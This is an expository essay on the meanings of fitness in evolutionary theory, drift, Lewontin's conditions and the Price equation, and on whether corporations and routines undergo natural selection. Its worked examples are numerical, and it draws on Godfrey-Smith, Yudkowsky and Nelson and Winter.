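# Inclusive fitness, the definitions of fitness in evolutionary theory, and their use in arguments about AI competition

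## What fitness measures

In evolutionary biology, fitness is a measure of how successfully an organism, or a type of organism, reproduces in a given environment. Natural selection depends on differences in fitness. A trait becomes more common when organisms with it leave more offspring than organisms without it, and offspring resemble their parents in that trait. Over about a century of quantifying this idea, biologists have given the word "fitness" several meanings. It can mean the number of offspring an organism leaves, the number it could have been expected to leave, its success relative to the rest of its population, the growth of its line of descent over many generations, or a total that includes its effects on relatives. These quantities often agree, but when they differ, an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

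### From a phrase to a number

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in his *Principles of Biology* (1864), after reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, urged Darwin in 1866 to adopt the phrase, because "natural selection" led readers to imagine somebody doing the selecting. Darwin added it to the fifth edition of the *Origin* in 1869 as another name for natural selection. By "fittest" he meant best suited to the conditions of a place. People also used the phrase in arguments about economics and society, where it came to suggest the strongest or the most deserving, and many readers still understand it that way.

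Fitness became a technical quantity in the 1920s and early 1930s, when R. A. Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright founded population genetics, the mathematical study of how the genetic make-up of populations changes. It let them express Darwin's intuition mathematically. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitness had more than one version from the start. Haldane used an individual's expected number of surviving offspring, while the standard model named after Wright and Fisher used an individual's expected share of the next generation's genes.

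A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that can influence what the offspring are like. Most genes come in several variants. An organism's genotype is the set of variants it carries, either across all its genes or only those under study. A trait is a characteristic of an organism, such as wing colour or running speed. A population is a group of organisms of one species that live in the same area and breed or compete with one another. A generation is one full life cycle, from newborn to newborn.

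Absolute fitness, usually written W, is the number of offspring that an individual or type leaves, or is expected to leave, per generation. The count must span the whole life cycle, so that it includes survival as well as birth. If a plant sets 200 seeds and one in a hundred grows into a plant that sets seed, its absolute fitness is 2. The examples below use organisms that reproduce alone, as bacteria do, because a second parent complicates the counting without changing the idea.

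Take a population with 100 individuals of type A and 100 of type B. Each A leaves 1.2 offspring on average and each B leaves 1.0, and then the parents die. The next generation has 120 A and 100 B, and A's share has risen from 50% to 120/220, or 54.5%. Doubling both figures, or halving them, changes the size of the population a great deal and A's share not at all:

| Offspring per A | Offspring per B | Next generation | Population size | A's share |
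|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 120 A, 100 B | 220 | 54.5% |
| 2.4 | 2.0 | 240 A, 200 B | 440 | 54.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 A, 50 B | 110 | 54.5% |

The shares depend only on how the two types compare, which is measured by relative fitness, a type's absolute fitness divided by the population's mean. In the first row the mean is 1.1, so A's relative fitness is 1.2/1.1 = 1.09 and B's is 1.0/1.1 = 0.91. Multiplying a type's present share by its relative fitness gives its share in the next generation, which for A is 0.5 × 1.09 = 0.545. A type's share therefore grows exactly when its relative fitness is above 1.

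Relative fitness in this sense changes as the population changes. After one generation, A makes up more of the population, which raises the mean to 1.109 and lowers A's relative fitness to 1.08, although no individual A does worse than its parents did. A's share still rises, to 59% after two generations, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. To get a constant figure, geneticists choose a reference type, usually the common one, set its fitness at 1 and write the other type's fitness as 1 + s, where s is the selection coefficient. Here s is 1.2/1.0 − 1 = 0.2 in every row of the table.

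Much smaller coefficients are enough to transform a population. Smith and colleagues give a formula for the time a successful variant takes to spread from a single copy to the whole population. For a variant with s = 0.01 in a population of a million, the formula gives a little under 2,000 generations, which can take only months in bacteria. Results like this persuaded biologists that selection works fast enough to be a major cause of evolution.

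In the last row of the table, A is the fitter type and its share grows, but the whole population shrinks by almost half in one generation. A type can therefore take over a population that is dying out. Smith and colleagues warn that models that start from relative fitness cannot show this decline, because the modeller holds the population's size constant however badly its members do. Relative fitness also cannot be compared across populations. An animal with a relative fitness of 1.1 in its herd may leave fewer young than one with a relative fitness of 0.9 in a different herd.

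These calculations don't include strength, health or quality. Mules are strong, hardy and long-lived, but almost all are sterile and so have zero fitness. Fitness also depends on surroundings, as in the textbook case of the peppered moth, which *Taming fitness* (Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat, 2020) uses throughout its argument. On pale birch bark, pale moths escape the birds that eat dark ones. Where a factory blackens the trees, the advantage reverses. A pale moth there is less fit than its grandparents were, though it is just as healthy and well made.

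Commercial success is also distinct from fitness, because profits and sales are counts of money and customers rather than offspring. To use them as measures of fitness, someone would have to specify what counts as offspring and show that higher profits go with having more of them.

### The charge of circularity

Suppose a biologist says that dark moths spread because they were the fittest, and identifies the fittest moths as those that left the most offspring. The explanation is circular because fitness is defined by the outcome it is supposed to explain. Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat trace this complaint to several twentieth-century philosophers, of whom Karl Popper is the best known. Popper argued that a theory built on such a definition is unfalsifiable. Whichever organisms reproduce most are the fittest by definition, so no observation could count against the claim that the fittest reproduce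 most.

If fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves, luck alone can make one individual fitter than another. The philosopher Michael Scriven published an example in 1959. Two identical twins have the same genes and build, and live in the same place. Lightning kills one before it breeds, and the other goes on to have three offspring. By this definition the survivor was fitter, even though it had no feature that its twin lacked.

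Robert Brandon, in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty, in 1979, proposed that fitness is a propensity, meaning a probabilistic disposition to survive and reproduce that an organism has because of its traits and its environment. Most philosophers of biology came to accept this view. It allows an organism to be fitter than its neighbour and still leave fewer young, just as a thin vase is more fragile than a thick one even if it once falls without breaking.

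Expected fitness measures this propensity as a number. It is the sum of each possible number of offspring multiplied by its probability. An individual of type A might have a 40% chance of leaving no offspring and a 20% chance each of leaving one, two or three. Its expected fitness is then (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) + (0.2 × 3) = 1.2. Over many individuals of type A, the average number of offspring would be close to 1.2. If both twins were of type A, both had an expected fitness of 1.2, regardless of the lightning.

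Under this definition, the number of offspring organisms actually leave is evidence about their fitness but does not define it, just as a run of tosses is evidence about whether a coin is fair. Someone can predict from the colour of the bark that dark moths will do better, and be wrong. Saying that A spread because it was fitter also rules out the explanation that it spread by luck.

Some circularity survives the repair. It is close to a theorem of probability that types with higher expected reproduction will, on average, reproduce more. *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection* (Matthen and Ariew, 2002) makes a similar point about Darwin's and Wallace's principle in its barest form, that a heritable trait which helps its bearers leave more descendants will increase its share. The paper describes this as a mathematical truth. It also reports the usual reply, that whether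 a given trait has this effect in a given place is a matter of fact that people have to investigate. That reply seems sufficient, because being mathematically true is not a defect in the principle, and specific applications of it, such as the claim that soot gave dark moths the advantage, could have been false.

Philosophers still argue about the twins. Elliott Sober (2020), in *Fitness and the Twins*, defends the deflationary view that evolutionary theory need not decide whether the twins were equally fit, because the theory is fundamentally about the fitness of traits, not of single organisms. The 1.2 in the worked example fits this reading well, since it is an average over everyone who is an A. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defines fitness for organisms as well as types and defends a fuller version of the propensity view. On her account, fitness is a probabilistic ability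 that rests on heritable physical traits, and it is relative to a particular environment, population and number of generations. A claim that one thing is fitter than another is therefore indefinite unless it specifies all three.

### Chance and drift

The lightning also illustrates drift, which is change in a type's share of the population due to chance rather than differences in expected fitness. Killing one twin lowered their type's share without making the type less fit. A single death changes the share more in a small population. If the twins were the only members of their type in a population of four, the type's share falls from 50% to 33%. If the type had 500 members in a population of 1,000, its share falls only to 49.95%.

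Drift affects the outcome even when one type has a clear advantage. If the number of offspring per individual in the earlier example of 100 A's and 100 B's follows a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the mean, the most likely outcome is still close to 120 A offspring and 100 B offspring. But in about one case in eleven, the B's will leave at least as many offspring as the A's, so the fitter type will not increase its share of the population. With 10,000 of each type, this practically never happens.

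New variants are the most exposed to chance, because each starts in a single individual, and even beneficial ones are usually lost. Haldane calculated that a beneficial mutation in a large population of steady size has a chance of about 2s of escaping early extinction, where s is its selective advantage. A mutation with a 2% advantage therefore has about a 4% chance of establishing itself. In a simulated population of 20 that Smith and colleagues use as an illustration, a mutation with a 12.5% advantage takes over roughly a quarter of the time, compared with one time in twenty for a mutation with no advantage.

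Matthen and Ariew argue that one generally cannot sort the events in a population's history into selection and luck, or drift. They imagine two animals that differ only in eyesight. If the weak-eyed animal falls off a cliff, its death looks like selection, and if lightning kills the sharp-eyed one, that death looks like drift. But when a fair coin is tossed four times, the same coin and the same kind of toss explain both two heads and two tails and the less probable result of four heads. The first result is six times as probable, but the second involves no extra element of chance. Likewise, when the better of two traits takes over in one population and dies out in another just like it, the same set of probabilities may account for both outcomes.

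On this view, statements about drift apply to large collections of similar cases. Biologists can say that novelties such as human hairlessness are more likely to take hold in small populations, but not that chance contributed 40% to the hairlessness of humans. Matthen and Ariew allow in a footnote that there may be exceptions where investigators can identify every individual cause, but such records rarely exist for natural populations.

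### Whether one definition can serve

Absolute, relative and expected fitness, the three forms described so far, are among many concepts of fitness in the literature. *Measured, modeled, and causal conceptions of fitness* (2012), an essay on how to classify these concepts, lists a dozen labels, including viability, number of offspring, reproductive value, intrinsic growth rate and invasion fitness. According to the essay, they all quantify in some way how much organisms contribute, or probably will contribute, to the make-up of a later population.

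Measuring fitness per generation and per day can give different results even in simple cases. In an example adapted from Smith and colleagues, one type gives birth at a rate of 0.2 offspring a day and dies at a rate of 0.1 a day, so it lives ten days on average and leaves two offspring. A second type gives birth and dies twice as fast, so it lives five days on average and also leaves two. The types are equally fit per generation, but per day the first grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the second at 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. After a fire or a flood that kills most of the population and leaves room for the rest to multiply, the faster type will make up a growing share of the population, which the count per generation does not predict.

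Difficulties like these led the philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin to argue, in *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004), that Darwin's notion of being well suited to an environment and the reproductive rates of population genetics are distinct concepts from different schemes of explanation, and that neither can replace the other. The most they hoped for was a separate rule for each kind of life history, for predicting from the organisms' properties whether a type will increase.

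Two years earlier, Matthen and Ariew had drawn a similar distinction. "Vernacular fitness" is the everyday notion of an organism's overall competitive advantage, so far as it comes from heritable traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "ecological fitness". It allows comparisons but doesn't give numerical values. "Predictive fitness" is the quantity used in the equations, the expected rate at which a gene, trait or type will increase relative to others. Matthen and Ariew compare it to the expected return on an investment, which is an estimate of the investment's growth and not a cause of it. In their view, predictive fitness likewise measures evolutionary change without causing it.

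Matthen and Ariew were arguing against Sober's account in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), in which selection, mutation, migration and drift act on a population as forces act on a body in Newton's mechanics. Physicists can express the gravitational and electric forces on a charged drop of oil in the same units and add them to predict how the drop will move. Matthen and Ariew object that advantages in life can't be added this way. If a species cares for its young, resists malaria, and is rather weak but very quick, there is no common unit for totaling these traits. Geneticists therefore have to estimate overall fitness from the outcome, by counting offspring. Matthen and Ariew conclude that selection is a statistical trend that emerges from many individual births and deaths, not a force that pushes the population along.

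Rosenberg and Bouchard (2005) disputed this conclusion in *Matthen and Ariew's obituary for fitness*. Population genetics also answers part of the objection about adding up traits' effects, because survival rates at each life stage can be multiplied together with the number of offspring. If half of a plant's seeds germinate, a tenth of the seedlings reach maturity and each mature plant sets 40 seeds, absolute fitness is 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2. The effects of malaria resistance and running speed can be included in the same product once someone has measured how each affects survival at each stage. Matthen and Ariew are right that total fitness can't be calculated from a list of traits alone. Whichever side is right about causes, "it spread because it was fitter" explains little until someone names the trait and says how it led to more offspring.

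*Taming fitness* takes a third course, which treats the propensity view as worth keeping and asks how far anyone can measure a propensity. The paper describes it as disconcerting that two biologists with full information about the same population could disagree on whether natural selection had occurred, merely because they defined fitness differently.

A single number cannot fully describe how a type's offspring number varies. A type that always leaves two offspring and a type that leaves none or four with equal probability both have an expected fitness of 2, but a lone mutant of the second type has a 50% chance of leaving no offspring. The general form of Haldane's result accounts for this variation. It puts a beneficial mutant's chance of establishment at about 2s divided by the variance in offspring number, where s is the mutant's selective advantage. Doubling the variance therefore halves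 the chance of establishment, even though expected fitness is unchanged.

Averaging over different environments can also mislead, as Doulcier and colleagues illustrate with a game. A red coin nearly always lands heads and a blue coin nearly always tails, and a player scores a point for each head. If a die decides before every toss which coin to use, the player's average settles at half a point per toss, so the expected value is a good forecast. If the die decides only once, before the first toss, the player will average nearly one point or nearly none per toss, and a forecast of half a point will be wrong in every game. A wood permanently blackened by soot is like the second game. A moth's descendants there will live only in a dark wood, so averaging the moth's prospects over dark and pale woods gives a wrong forecast.

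Measuring fitness over a period long enough for the wood to turn dark and pale many times makes it predictive again. But over that time, some descendants of pale moths will mutate into dark ones, and some descendants of dark moths into pale ones, until the two lines' growth rates converge and fitness no longer distinguishes the types. Doulcier and colleagues conclude that no general value of fitness can both explain and predict. The concept works within a limited stretch of time and space where the environment does not change permanently. Outside those limits, they recommend methods that let the environment change along with the population.

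All three of them also co-wrote the 2026 review by Smith and colleagues, which allows more readily for several definitions. The review distinguishes the fitness that a modeller puts into a model from the fitness that comes out. The inputs are rates of birth, death and growth for individual organisms. The output is the fate of a genetic lineage, such as its chance of taking over. A model therefore needs at least two kinds of fitness, and Smith and colleagues see no reason to look for one universal principle behind them. They report that they disagree among themselves about whether fitness is a real property of organisms or only a reflection of births and deaths, but that their scheme works on either view, which suggests that the calculations depend little on the philosophical question.

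### How biologists proceed

Biologists mostly choose the measure that suits the organism and the question. In the field, they follow marked individuals and count their young. In the laboratory, they grow two strains of a microbe together and compare their numbers before and after. Others infer past selection from patterns in DNA sequences, without observing reproduction. Biologists use relative fitness to predict each type's share of the population, and absolute fitness to assess whether the population will persist.

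Even so, the choice of measure can mislead specialists. Microbiologists have long reported relative fitness as the ratio of two growth rates, and *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* shows that this ratio can misrepresent the strength of selection. Suppose that in a rich broth a mutant multiplies 120-fold in a day and the ordinary strain 100-fold. If they start in equal numbers, the mutant's share rises to 54.5%. In a poor broth the figures are 12-fold and 10-fold, and the share again rises to 54.5%. But growth rates are logarithms of these multiples, and their ratio is 1.04 in the rich broth and 1.08 in the poor one. Since a ratio of 1 means equal growth, selection looks about twice as strong in the poor broth. The difference between the growth rates, which is the selection coefficient per unit of time, is the same in both.

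## What selection requires besides competition

In the worked examples, the fitter type gained ground because its offspring were of the same type as their parent. Without that resemblance, extra offspring would not change the mix of types. Suppose that tall plants set twice as many seeds as short ones, but a plant's height depends only on how much rain its patch of soil gets. The tall plants are twice as fit, but the next generation is no taller than the last. Biologists who list the requirements for natural selection tend to include inheritance but not the struggle for scarce resources, which popular accounts emphasize while taking inheritance for granted.

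### Lewontin's conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is also heritable, meaning that parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more. A population will evolve while all three principles hold. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, because either genes or culture could produce the correlation between parents and offspring. The principles could therefore apply to anything that varies, reproduces and inherits, from molecules to ecosystems. He added that biologists widely accepted the idea of selection on units other than individual organisms, but almost nobody had directly verified it.

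Lewontin weakened his requirements in a later version, best known from a 1985 reprint. It requires that members of a species vary in their traits, that this variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in remote generations. Fitness itself no longer has to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to reproduction from then on. "Lewontin's conditions" below refers to this later version.

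Selection does not require competition. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share grows, though neither takes food from the other. He also reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it. When they added a substance that slows the copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers and with ample raw material, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary type by more than 1,000 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other.

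Competition matters once a population runs out of room. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* (2014) describes the rabbits that colonists brought to Australia. While the population was growing rapidly, the fittest rabbits multiplied, but so did many less fit ones. When a population stops growing, one type can increase in number only if another declines. Scarcity thus ties relative success to absolute success and may make the differences between types larger, but it doesn't make offspring resemble their parents.

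### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions do not determine how much a population will change. In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in a trait's average into a part due to differences in reproduction and a part due to differences between parents and their offspring.

Let z be a parent's value for the trait, such as its height in centimetres, and let w be its relative fitness, which averages 1 over all parents. Let z′ be the average trait value among its offspring, and let Δz be z′ − z. "Avg" means the average over all parents.

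1. The average trait among the parents is Avg(z).
2. A parent with more offspring counts for more in the next generation, so the average trait there is Avg(w × z′).
3. The change is Avg(w × z′) − Avg(z). Since z′ = z + Δz, this equals Avg(w × z) − Avg(z) + Avg(w × Δz).
4. The covariance of two quantities, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Because w averages 1, the covariance of w and z is Avg(w × z) − Avg(z), which is the first part of the expression in step 3.

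The result is the Price equation:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + Avg(w × Δz)

Cov(w, z) is the selection term. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and zero if the trait and the number of offspring are unrelated. (When the trait is fitness itself, this term is the variance in fitness, which is the basis of Fisher's fundamental theorem.) Avg(w × Δz) is the transmission term. It averages every difference in the trait between parents and their own offspring, with more weight on parents who have more offspring.

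Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, illustrates both terms with apples, following Price's own example. A grocer has three apples with quality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.5. A shopper takes the best one, so the average in the basket is 0.9, and the selection term accounts for the whole rise of 0.4. If the shopper's rough handling lowers every apple's score by 0.05, the basket's average is 0.85, the selection term is still 0.4 and the transmission term is −0.05. No apple has reproduced. The equation still applies because it allows each apple to count as its own descendant, which Lewontin's conditions do not allow.

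### Firms that take after their parents

Suppose that half of 200 firms are frugal. Each frugal firm leaves three spin-offs, each of the others leaves one, and then all the parent firms close. A frugal firm scores 1 and any other scores 0, so the average score is the frugal share. The mean number of spin-offs is 2, which makes relative fitness 1.5 for frugal firms and 0.5 for the rest. Avg(w × z) is then half of 1.5, or 0.75. Subtracting the initial share of 0.5 gives a selection term of 0.25.

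The change in the frugal share depends on how closely spin-offs resemble their parents. With perfect resemblance, every spin-off is the same type as its parent. With half resemblance, a spin-off has a 75% chance of being frugal if its parent is frugal and a 25% chance otherwise, midway between the parent's score and the average of 0.5. With no resemblance, every spin-off has a 50% chance.

| Resemblance | Frugal among 300 spin-offs of frugal firms | Frugal among 100 other spin-offs | New frugal share | Selection term | Transmission term | Change |
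|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 75% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half | 225 | 25 | 62.5% | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| None | 150 | 50 | 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

Frugal firms outdo the others by the same margin in every row, so an observer who watched only the competition among the parent firms could not tell the rows apart.

The degree of resemblance in this example is heritability. Biologists often measure it as the slope of the line that best predicts the offspring's trait from the parent's. The slope is 1 in the first row, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. In each row, the change is the slope times the selection term. Animal breeders use the same product to forecast how much a herd will respond to selection.

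When offspring resemble their parents imperfectly, the resemblance fades quickly over generations. At a heritability of 0.5, the spin-offs of frugal firms are 50 percentage points more likely to be frugal than the spin-offs of other firms. The gap then halves with each generation, to 25 points, 12.5, and about 6. By that point, knowing whether a firm is frugal barely helps predict whether its great-great-grandchildren will be.

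Whether selection can still accumulate depends on where spin-offs get the traits they do not inherit from their parents. Suppose those traits come from the founders' wider society, in which half of all people are frugal regardless of what happens among firms. Each generation then loses part of what earlier selection gained. If frugal firms continue to leave three spin-offs for every one left by other firms, their share rises to 62.5%, 66.7% and 67.9% over three generations and levels off at about 68%. With perfect inheritance, it would reach 75%, 90% and 96% over the same three generations and keep rising.

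Cattle breeders keep making progress for longer, although many of the traits they select for have heritabilities below one half. Calves inherit genes intact, even when the genes' effects on a particular calf are hard to see, and they regress toward the average of a herd that has itself improved. Low heritability from one generation to the next therefore slows selection, but it stops the effects of selection from accumulating only if nothing underlying the trait is passed on intact.

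### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

A population can meet all of Lewontin's conditions and still not evolve. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper gives an example with three short individuals and three tall ones. Each short individual leaves one short offspring. Two of the tall ones leave one tall offspring each, and the third leaves four tall and three short. Height varies, tall parents leave more offspring on average, and they tend to have taller offspring. Yet six of the twelve offspring are tall, the same proportion as among the parents, because the individual that reproduced most had the offspring that resembled it least. A survey of firms could go wrong in the same way if it gave a firm with one spin-off that closely resembled it as much weight as a firm with seven varied ones.

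The conditions can also hold by accident. Suppose frugal firms happen to cluster in a city where rents are low and starting a company is cheap. They will then leave more spin-offs, and the selection term can again be 0.25, although their thrift contributed nothing. To exclude such cases, Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. He argues that a verbal definition excludes them better than the available formulas, because a covariance has the same value whether or not the trait causes the difference in reproduction.

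Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, also ties selection to the effects of particular traits, using an example from Sober. Type A resists predators but falls ill easily, type B resists disease but is easily caught by predators, and the two survive equally well. A definition that requires fitness differences implies that there is no selection here, even though disease is removing A's and predators are removing B's. Similarly, two kinds of firm could leave equal numbers of spin-offs while their traits were under strong and opposite pressures.

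### Whether the equation explains anything

The Price equation follows from definitions and algebra, so it holds for every population, including the firms in the cheap city. Philosophers disagree about what it contributes. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (2020), Samir Okasha and Jun Otsuka find no fault with the mathematics but examine the common practice of attributing one term to natural selection and the other to biased transmission. *The Value of Price* (Baravalle, Roffé and colleagues, 2024) derives the equation as a theorem from a few basic concepts and concludes that it describes evolutionary processes without explaining them. A talk by some of the same philosophers, *Kinematic and dynamical aspects of the Price equation*, compares it to Galileo's account of motion, which describes how bodies fall but not the forces that make them fall.

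The Price equation can still be useful as a description that brings different subjects under one scheme. *The Mirror of Physics* (Luque and Baravalle, 2021) proposes it as the core of a general framework for evolutionary biology. *Towards a Pricean foundation for cultural evolutionary theory*, by the same two philosophers, extends it to culture, while granting that the equation has no definite empirical content of its own.

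Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the most ambitious case for unifying natural selection and machine learning. He divides any change in a system's parameters into four parts: a force that pushes toward better performance, a metric that rescales the push, a bias such as momentum, and noise. Natural selection and the algorithms that train machine-learning systems both fit this form. But an algorithm can improve a single neural network by adjusting its parameters, with no parents or offspring, so a system can fit Frank's scheme without meeting Lewontin's conditions.

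Other researchers have recently questioned whether there is a single Price equation. Matthijs van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, derives a generalised version that yields many Price-like equations, and he reconnects their terms with the statistics from which Price borrowed the vocabulary. Borgstede (2025), in *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set‑mappings*, drops the requirement that each ancestor be clearly linked to its descendants, so the link can be a matter of degree. This would suit a firm that takes some of its methods from its parent and the rest from rivals.

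The view that the equation only describes seems right for judging analogies. In the firms example, the equation turned three facts (three spin-offs, one spin-off, half resemblance) into a forecast of 0.125, but it would work the same way with any other values. We need separate evidence to establish whether the facts are true and what causes them. The forecast also covers only one generation, and as Godfrey-Smith notes in his textbook chapter, one cannot always use the equation's output to calculate the next.

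### Do corporations evolve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that limited resources, replication and competition between replicators can all be present and still produce very little selection. He uses the Price equation to argue against the common prediction that natural selection will go on forever because resources are limited and competitors pass on their characteristics.

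For selection to accumulate, traits must be inherited accurately. Corporations compete, sometimes spin off others, and sometimes die, but much of a corporation's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied into a spin-off. Yudkowsky reasons that if great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can accumulate over about four generations at most. DNA copies with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, which is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to last the 768 generations it needs, on his figures, to spread through a population. Another gene that depends on it can then begin to spread. Even if corporations copied themselves perfectly, he estimates that they have had ten generations at most.

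Yudkowsky accepts that bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so that existing firms are more competent on average than newly founded ones. Stars that burn out early likewise disappear from the night sky, but long-lived stars do not pass on their longevity, so nobody expects to find stars with intricate parts for burning longer. Yudkowsky measures what selection contributes in bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. If one firm in eight survives, survival supplies three bits, since three halvings leave an eighth. A complex feature of a corporation takes hundreds of bits to specify, and those come from the people who designed it.

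His other case is nanodevices, hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves almost perfectly. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed encrypting their instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole set. Any error in the instructions would then ruin the copy, and most assembly errors would not pass to the next generation. A rare heritable flaw that did help might cut the time for making a copy from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. With almost no variation in the trait or in reproduction, the selection term would be almost zero, however faithful the copying.

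Yudkowsky ends with a more demanding list of conditions than Lewontin's. Entities must replicate, and they must vary substantially in their characteristics and in how much they reproduce. The two must be persistently correlated. Inheritance must be faithful over a long range. New individuals must frequently make up a large fraction of the population, and all these conditions must hold through many rounds. He claims that together they are enough to produce complex adaptations.

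One reader replied to the post that the list may be necessary for new complex structures, but that selection can have important results without them. In the reader's example, self-replicating machines have a circuit that stops replication at a set point, and one machine's offspring lack a working circuit. A single round of selection among the existing variants would then be enough for a disaster.

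Another reply is that firms evolve in a looser sense. They pass employees, documents, software and business methods to other firms, and the frequencies of these things change over time, which fits the spirit of the biologists' definition. On this view, an analogy with evolution can be informative even if firms fail some of the conditions on Yudkowsky's list. A sceptic answered that this was at best small-scale change, and asked where the radically new forms were.

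These positions conflict less than they appear to. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter distinguishes distribution explanations, of why some existing variants are common and others rare, from origin explanations, of how a variant came to exist at all. Selection helps to explain origins by multiplying intermediate forms. If an eye is one mutation away from a certain genetic background, a thousand copies of that background give the mutation a thousand places to occur. Bankruptcy alone removes failed firms without making copies of the survivors.

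Changing the proportions of existing types takes much less. If one firm in 1,000 is frugal, inheritance is perfect, and each frugal firm leaves three spin-offs while every other firm leaves one, frugal firms will be the majority after seven generations, within Yudkowsky's limit of ten. His argument therefore succeeds against the idea that competition alone will give corporations intricate adaptations that nobody designed. His title overstates this conclusion, because the argument does not show that selection among corporations is weak or that its effects would be harmless.

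He also gives no measurement of how closely corporations resemble their parents, and some evidence suggests that the resemblance is not negligible. Steven Klepper's *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital of the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2007) found that more successful early carmakers produced more spin-offs, which tended to outperform those of less successful firms. This looks like the heritable fitness in Lewontin's 1970 version, but the study covers a few decades of one industry and does not establish which traits the spin-offs inherited.

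### Routines as the thing inherited

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that he had picked the wrong unit of selection. Eric Beinhocker argues in *The Origin of Wealth* (2006) that markets select business plans, broadly defined, and the commenter believed that these plans meet all the requirements. Another commenter doubted this because ideas blur as they pass from one mind to another.

Economists had this argument decades earlier. Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 that markets select profitable firms even if no manager knows how to maximise profit. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms have nothing like genes and that people decide deliberately how they grow. Sidney Winter pointed out in 1964 that the selection argument holds only if firms that did well in one period keep doing the same things in the next.

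Winter and Richard Nelson filled this gap with *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their account, firms follow routines, the regular ways in which they set prices, hire people, make things and decide what to research. Routines outlast individual employees because they reside in the habits and shared know-how of the workforce. In Nelson and Winter's models, firms with profitable routines expand, while firms with disappointing profits search for better routines by varying their own or imitating those of others. A routine can therefore spread without any firm leaving offspring, because its firm grows or because rivals adopt it. Nelson and Winter readily called their theory Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, because firms pass on what they have learned and change their routines when they are in trouble.

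Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen made the biological scheme more explicit in *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). They treat routines as replicators, which are copied, and firms as interactors, whose success or failure determines which routines spread. They also distinguish selection that only eliminates, like the shopper's choice of apples, from selection in which the survivors have successors. When firms go bankrupt and nothing is copied from the survivors, selection only eliminates.

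In his textbook chapter, Godfrey-Smith is sceptical of explaining selection with two kinds of thing, replicators and interactors, a scheme that goes back to the philosopher David Hull. Lewontin's conditions involve only one kind of thing, whose members vary, reproduce and inherit. By that standard, someone who says that routines evolve has to show that routines themselves meet the conditions, and cannot combine the reproduction of one thing with competition between others.

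Firms vary enormously in how faithfully they copy routines, and even a useful routine may not spread much. The chip maker Intel has a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which engineers reproduce a working factory's equipment and procedures down to small details. At the other extreme, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that W. Edwards Deming tried to spread statistical quality control among American manufacturers from the 1930s to the 1980s, and that few companies had adopted it.

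### Selection by degrees

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith treats meeting these conditions as a matter of degree. Any population with variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction counts as Darwinian in a minimal sense. In paradigm cases, selection can build complex new structures, such as eyes. Marginal cases meet the conditions only weakly or partly, and selection explains less about them. Godfrey-Smith compares populations along several dimensions.

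Selection also requires accurate copying. If a method has 100 parts and each part is copied correctly 99% of the time, only 37% of copies are free of errors, and small improvements get lost among the mistakes. Digital files are copied far more accurately, which is one reason people draw analogies between AI systems and evolving organisms.

Continuity concerns the fitness landscape, which maps each possible design to its fitness. The landscape is smooth if similar designs do about equally well, so a population can improve by small steps. It is rugged if changing one part of a working design usually ruins it. An airline that copies a rival's quick turnarounds but keeps its own mixed fleet and crowded hub may do worse than before. For such firms, the useful changes are large, coordinated and hard to find by trial and error.

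Dependence on intrinsic traits is the extent to which an individual's success comes from what it is like rather than where it happens to be. The twin killed by lightning and the frugal firms in the cheap city are at the low end of this scale. Jeler draws the boundary so that selection can act on intrinsic properties, other properties that they cause, and properties that depend on comparisons between individuals, such as being the tallest in a group.

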